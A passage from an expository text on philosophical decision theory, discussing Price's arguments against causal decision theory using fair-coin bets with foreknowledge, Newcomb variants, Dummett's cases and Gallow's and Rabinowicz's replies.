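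Michael Dummett had also suggested, in 1964, that causation gets its direction from the world as well as from us. He imagined intelligent trees that could observe but not act. In their world, saplings shrink into pips and apples leap from the ground onto branches. Dummett thought the trees would have to explain events by later ones, and so would discover an asymmetry without being agents. He allowed that their concept of a cause would be thinner than ours. Price can therefore accept the example, provided the thinner concept isn't the one that matters for choice.

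### A fair coin that usually lands tails

Price's argument about chance starts with a bet that costs nothing. God offers an agent these payoffs on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

If she goes by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Satan, whom she knows to be reliable, then tells her that the coin is indeed fair, but that it lands tails about 99 percent of the time when she bets. If she uses this figure instead, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50.

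Lewis held that credence should follow known chances unless a person has "inadmissible evidence", meaning direct information about how a chance process turns out, such as a crystal ball might give. He called it an "obvious blunder" to have a credence of one half that a fair coin will land heads on the next toss when you know it will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. So Lewis's agent should believe Satan and bet on tails.

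In a variation of the case, she may also decline to bet. Satan's figure applies only when she bets, and when she doesn't, the coin lands tails half the time. Her evidence about the coin is now conditional on her own act, so Lewis's U leaves it out. Price thinks the only unconditional credence available is 0.5, and with that credence CDT favours heads.

Whatever Lewis recommends, he has a problem. If he says heads in both versions, he ignores evidence that he thinks should override chance. If he says tails in both, he uses the conditional credences that he wanted to exclude. If he says tails in the first version and heads in the second, the agent changes her bet because she has gained the option to decline, which nobody would take because it means turning down free money.

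For chancy outcomes, Lewis used dependency hypotheses about the chances themselves. Only one applies here, that the coin is fair whatever she does, so the weights no longer matter. But she still has to work out what a bet on heads is worth if the coin is fair, and Price points out that she must again choose between the chances and Satan's figure.

### What Lewis said about foreknowledge

In his 1981 paper, Lewis set aside such cases, in which agents think they have foreknowledge of chance outcomes. He said that he had no firm views about them and thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". On 11 March 1982 he wrote to Rabinowicz that it seemed "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" for such an agent. He added that perhaps the distinction between rational and irrational conduct presupposes something that fails in these cases.

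Letters from this exchange form the appendix to Price's 2009 preprint, *The Lion, the 'Which?' and the Wardrobe*. Price objects that CDT escapes defeat here only "by withdrawing from the field". The original Newcomb problem is just as extraordinary, and Lewis never hesitated to take both boxes there.

The complaint is fair, but it does not show that Lewis contradicted himself. He had a firm view about what the agent should believe and no view about what she should do. That is odd, because the choice hardly seems mysterious for someone who is 99 percent confident of tails and is offered these bets. But his position does not commit him to betting on heads or to taking one box.

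### From the coin to the boxes

Price changes the story again to get from the coin to Newcomb's problem. God will put $1,000,000 in the opaque box tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99 percent of those who take one box and heads for 99 percent of those who take both. EDT's values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same as when Satan fills the box by prediction.

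A causalist can try to accept Satan's advice about the bets but not about the boxes. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads. But according to the causalist, someone who takes one box and finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

Price contests that last claim by borrowing an idea from Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on what a person should believe given all her evidence. For Hall, chances that didn't reflect Satan's information would not be the real chances. The chance of tails is then higher if she takes one box than if she takes both. Since causes normally raise the chances of their effects, Price concludes that her choice influences the coin. On this view, if she had taken both boxes, she would probably have found the opaque one empty. More generally, he proposes that B depends causally on A if an expert advising a deliberating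 agent would assign B a different probability given A.

Price does not insist on this use of the word "cause". We could keep the ordinary one and say that in very strange cases the rational choice does not follow the causes, much as Lewis said that credence does not always follow chance. She should take one box either way. Lewis would not call anything in a rival theory "chance" unless the theory's defenders could show why knowing about it should constrain credence. Price likewise asks causalists who disagree with him to show why causation as they understand it should constrain choice.

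Price wants his account to agree with CDT on medical problems, so he needs a way to separate them from the strange cases. He asks what would happen if a random device made the choice. If a lottery sent some people to smoke and others to abstain, both sides would expect the gene to be equally common in the two groups. Abstaining would then bring no benefit to offset the lost pleasure, so the agent should smoke. But if Satan can foresee even the result of a lottery, people whom the lottery sends to take one box will still end up rich, so the agent should take one box.

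The same test gives different results for Newcomb's original problem depending on the kind of predictor. A predictor who relies on psychology, however good his record, would do badly at predicting choices made by lottery, and Price accepts that an evidentialist facing such a predictor should take both boxes. So he disagrees with Lewis only about kinds of predictor that we have no reason to believe exist.

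Lotteries are a sensible test of causal influence, but the agent isn't choosing by lottery. In the clinic example, smokers had the gene more often than abstainers even though all of them reasoned as she does. Random assignment would remove the difference, but nobody assigned those people at random. Price still has to explain why she should calculate as though she were choosing by lottery.

### Price and Liu's dilemma

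In 2018 Price and Liu turned the demand for an explanation into a dilemma, using an example from Dummett's 1954 paper. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it rational to go on saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which a causalist will call a waste because the contents are already settled. But Dummett, who called the connection "quasi-causation" in 1954, was calling it backwards causality by 1964. If the second description is right, CDT itself recommends paying the twopence. If the causalist rejects that description because causes never come after their effects, she must explain why rational choice should respect that rule when people who break it pay fewer bills. If she instead identifies causes by asking what it is rational to do for the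 sake of what, she has to know whether paying the twopence is rational before she can apply CDT, so the theory can't settle the dispute.

The dilemma is serious for causalists who argue about perfect predictors. It matters much less for the smoking gene, because there the two sides agree about the causes, and neither thinks that smoking gives a person the gene.

### Can CDT handle foreknowledge?

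Rabinowicz's own solution, in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009), is to calculate with "centered" chances, which also depend on what happens after the choice. If a very unlikely accident ruins an action, the accident's ordinary chance was low, but its centered chance is one. The agent doesn't know the centered chances, so she spreads her credence over the possibilities. Foreknowledge can then affect her choice by changing that credence. Rabinowicz says his theory gives nearly the same practical advice as earlier ones, except in some "rather peculiar cases".

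Gallow defends CDT in a similar way in *Decision and Foreknowledge*. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, and a reliable oracle says that the coin will land tails. An agent told to calculate with the chances would value the bet at $25 and accept it, and Gallow calls this terrible advice. Gallow says the mistake is to assume that what would happen if she bet depends only on the chances. Betting has no influence on the coin, so if it is going to land tails, it would still land tails if she bet. So the bet is worth −$50 to someone who believes the oracle.

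This rule also gives a sensible answer in Price's example. Let b be the agent's credence that she will bet. Then

P(heads) = 0.01b + 0.5(1 − b)

U(bet on heads) = 100 × P(heads)

U(bet on tails) = 50 × (1 − P(heads))

If she is sure that she won't bet, heads is worth $50 and tails $25. If she is sure that she will, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50. Tails is better when b, her credence that she will bet, is above about 0.34. She can see that betting is free, so b should be close to 1, and CDT recommends tails whether or not she is allowed to decline the bet. All the credences in the calculation are unconditional, as Lewis required. A causalist can therefore avoid Price's three-way problem, provided that b exists.

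The rule does not lead to taking one box, even when the contents depend on a coin at midnight. Gallow discusses a case with the same structure. Santa has left two parcels, one for the agent and one for her sister. One holds a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent must put a decorative sticker on one parcel, and an oracle says that the parcel with the sticker holds the toy. According to EDT, she should put the sticker on her own. Gallow replies that the sticker does not affect which parcel holds the toy. If the toy were worth $100 to her and she paid $90 to put the sticker on her own parcel, a friend who could see inside the parcels would know that she was wasting her money, whichever parcel held the toy.

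This is the old argument for taking both boxes, and an evidentialist will answer that people who put the sticker on their own parcels get more toys. But Gallow only aims to show that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, and it creates none in this case.

Gallow admits that CDT has more trouble with a pauper who must go into battle tomorrow. He has a 90 percent chance of surviving with armour and a 10 percent chance without it, but armour would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Let survival be worth 10 to him and his savings 1, and let c be his credence that he will buy the armour. Then

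U(buy) = 9 + c

U(don't buy) = 11 − 9c

CDT recommends buying if c is above 0.2 and not buying if it is below, so the right choice depends on what he expects himself to do. Gallow regards this as a real fault, but one that CDT already has in cases without foreknowledge.

EDT gives a steady answer, because the pauper is certain to survive either way. Not buying is worth 11 and buying 10, so he should fight without armour. But Price's proposal seems to imply that armour would have no influence on whether this man survives, which is very hard to believe. If Price keeps the ordinary meaning of "cause", he avoids that implication but must still advise the pauper not to buy the armour. Lewis's doubt about whether anything counts as rational conduct in such cases looks more reasonable here than in the coin case.

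Gallow also discusses a medical case from Reuben Stern. Smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone still deciding whether to smoke that their lungs will blacken. Stern thinks they may as well enjoy the cigarette. Gallow disagrees, at least if hardly anything else blackens lungs. Abstaining would then be good evidence that the oracle was wrong, so the person should not rely on the prophecy while deciding. An evidentialist can say the same, since cancer is then less likely given abstaining than given smoking.

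### Predicting one's own choice

Several of these calculations use a person's credence about what she will do. Liu and Price deny that she has such a credence while she is deciding. The philosopher Isaac Levi had held a similar view, and Price finds it in Ramsey too. If they are right, b does not exist, and the causalist can't use it to conclude in favor of tails.

Rabinowicz, who like Hájek rejects Levi's view, summed it up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Gallow's example of someone who knows that they will sleep in and miss an important meeting fits both sides of this dispute. The person can predict their choice, and it is still irrational. But Gallow adds that they could lose that knowledge if they seriously considered getting up. So neither side would let the person treat the prediction as a fixed fact and reason from it. The two sides disagree about whether the person still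 has any credence to use, and CDT needs one in the coin case.

James Joyce, a causalist, argued in 2007 that a person's beliefs about her own free acts are evidence for their own truth. He was answering Jeffrey, who had come to suspect that people in Newcomb problems know too much about their acts to be really choosing. Price thinks Joyce's point helps evidentialists more than causalists, because an agent with this authority over what she will do need not treat the act as a symptom of something else.

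Others have turned to causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams of causes and effects with rules connecting them to probabilities. Meek and Glymour argued that the theory of these diagrams gives an agent reason to treat her own interventions as evidence only about their effects. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* disputes this, arguing that the theory constrains objective chances, not credences. Even an agent certain of the chances may have foreknowledge that makes her intervention evidence about something it doesn't affect.

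Price adapts his own argument for ignoring such evidence from Dummett's work on affecting the past. Suppose a woman believes that everyone with the gene smokes and that nobody else does. She could take a genetic test and then do the opposite of what the result predicts. Price concludes that a free agent can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could have found out before deciding.

This works against a perfect correlation. A weaker one can hold even if everyone is free to defy it, because most people don't want to. Carriers who have seen their results may still smoke more often than other people because they enjoy it more. For a woman who knows her result, smoking is no further evidence about the gene. But the woman with the leftover 0.12 hasn't taken the test, and that she could have taken it is no reason for her to ignore what her choice suggests about her.
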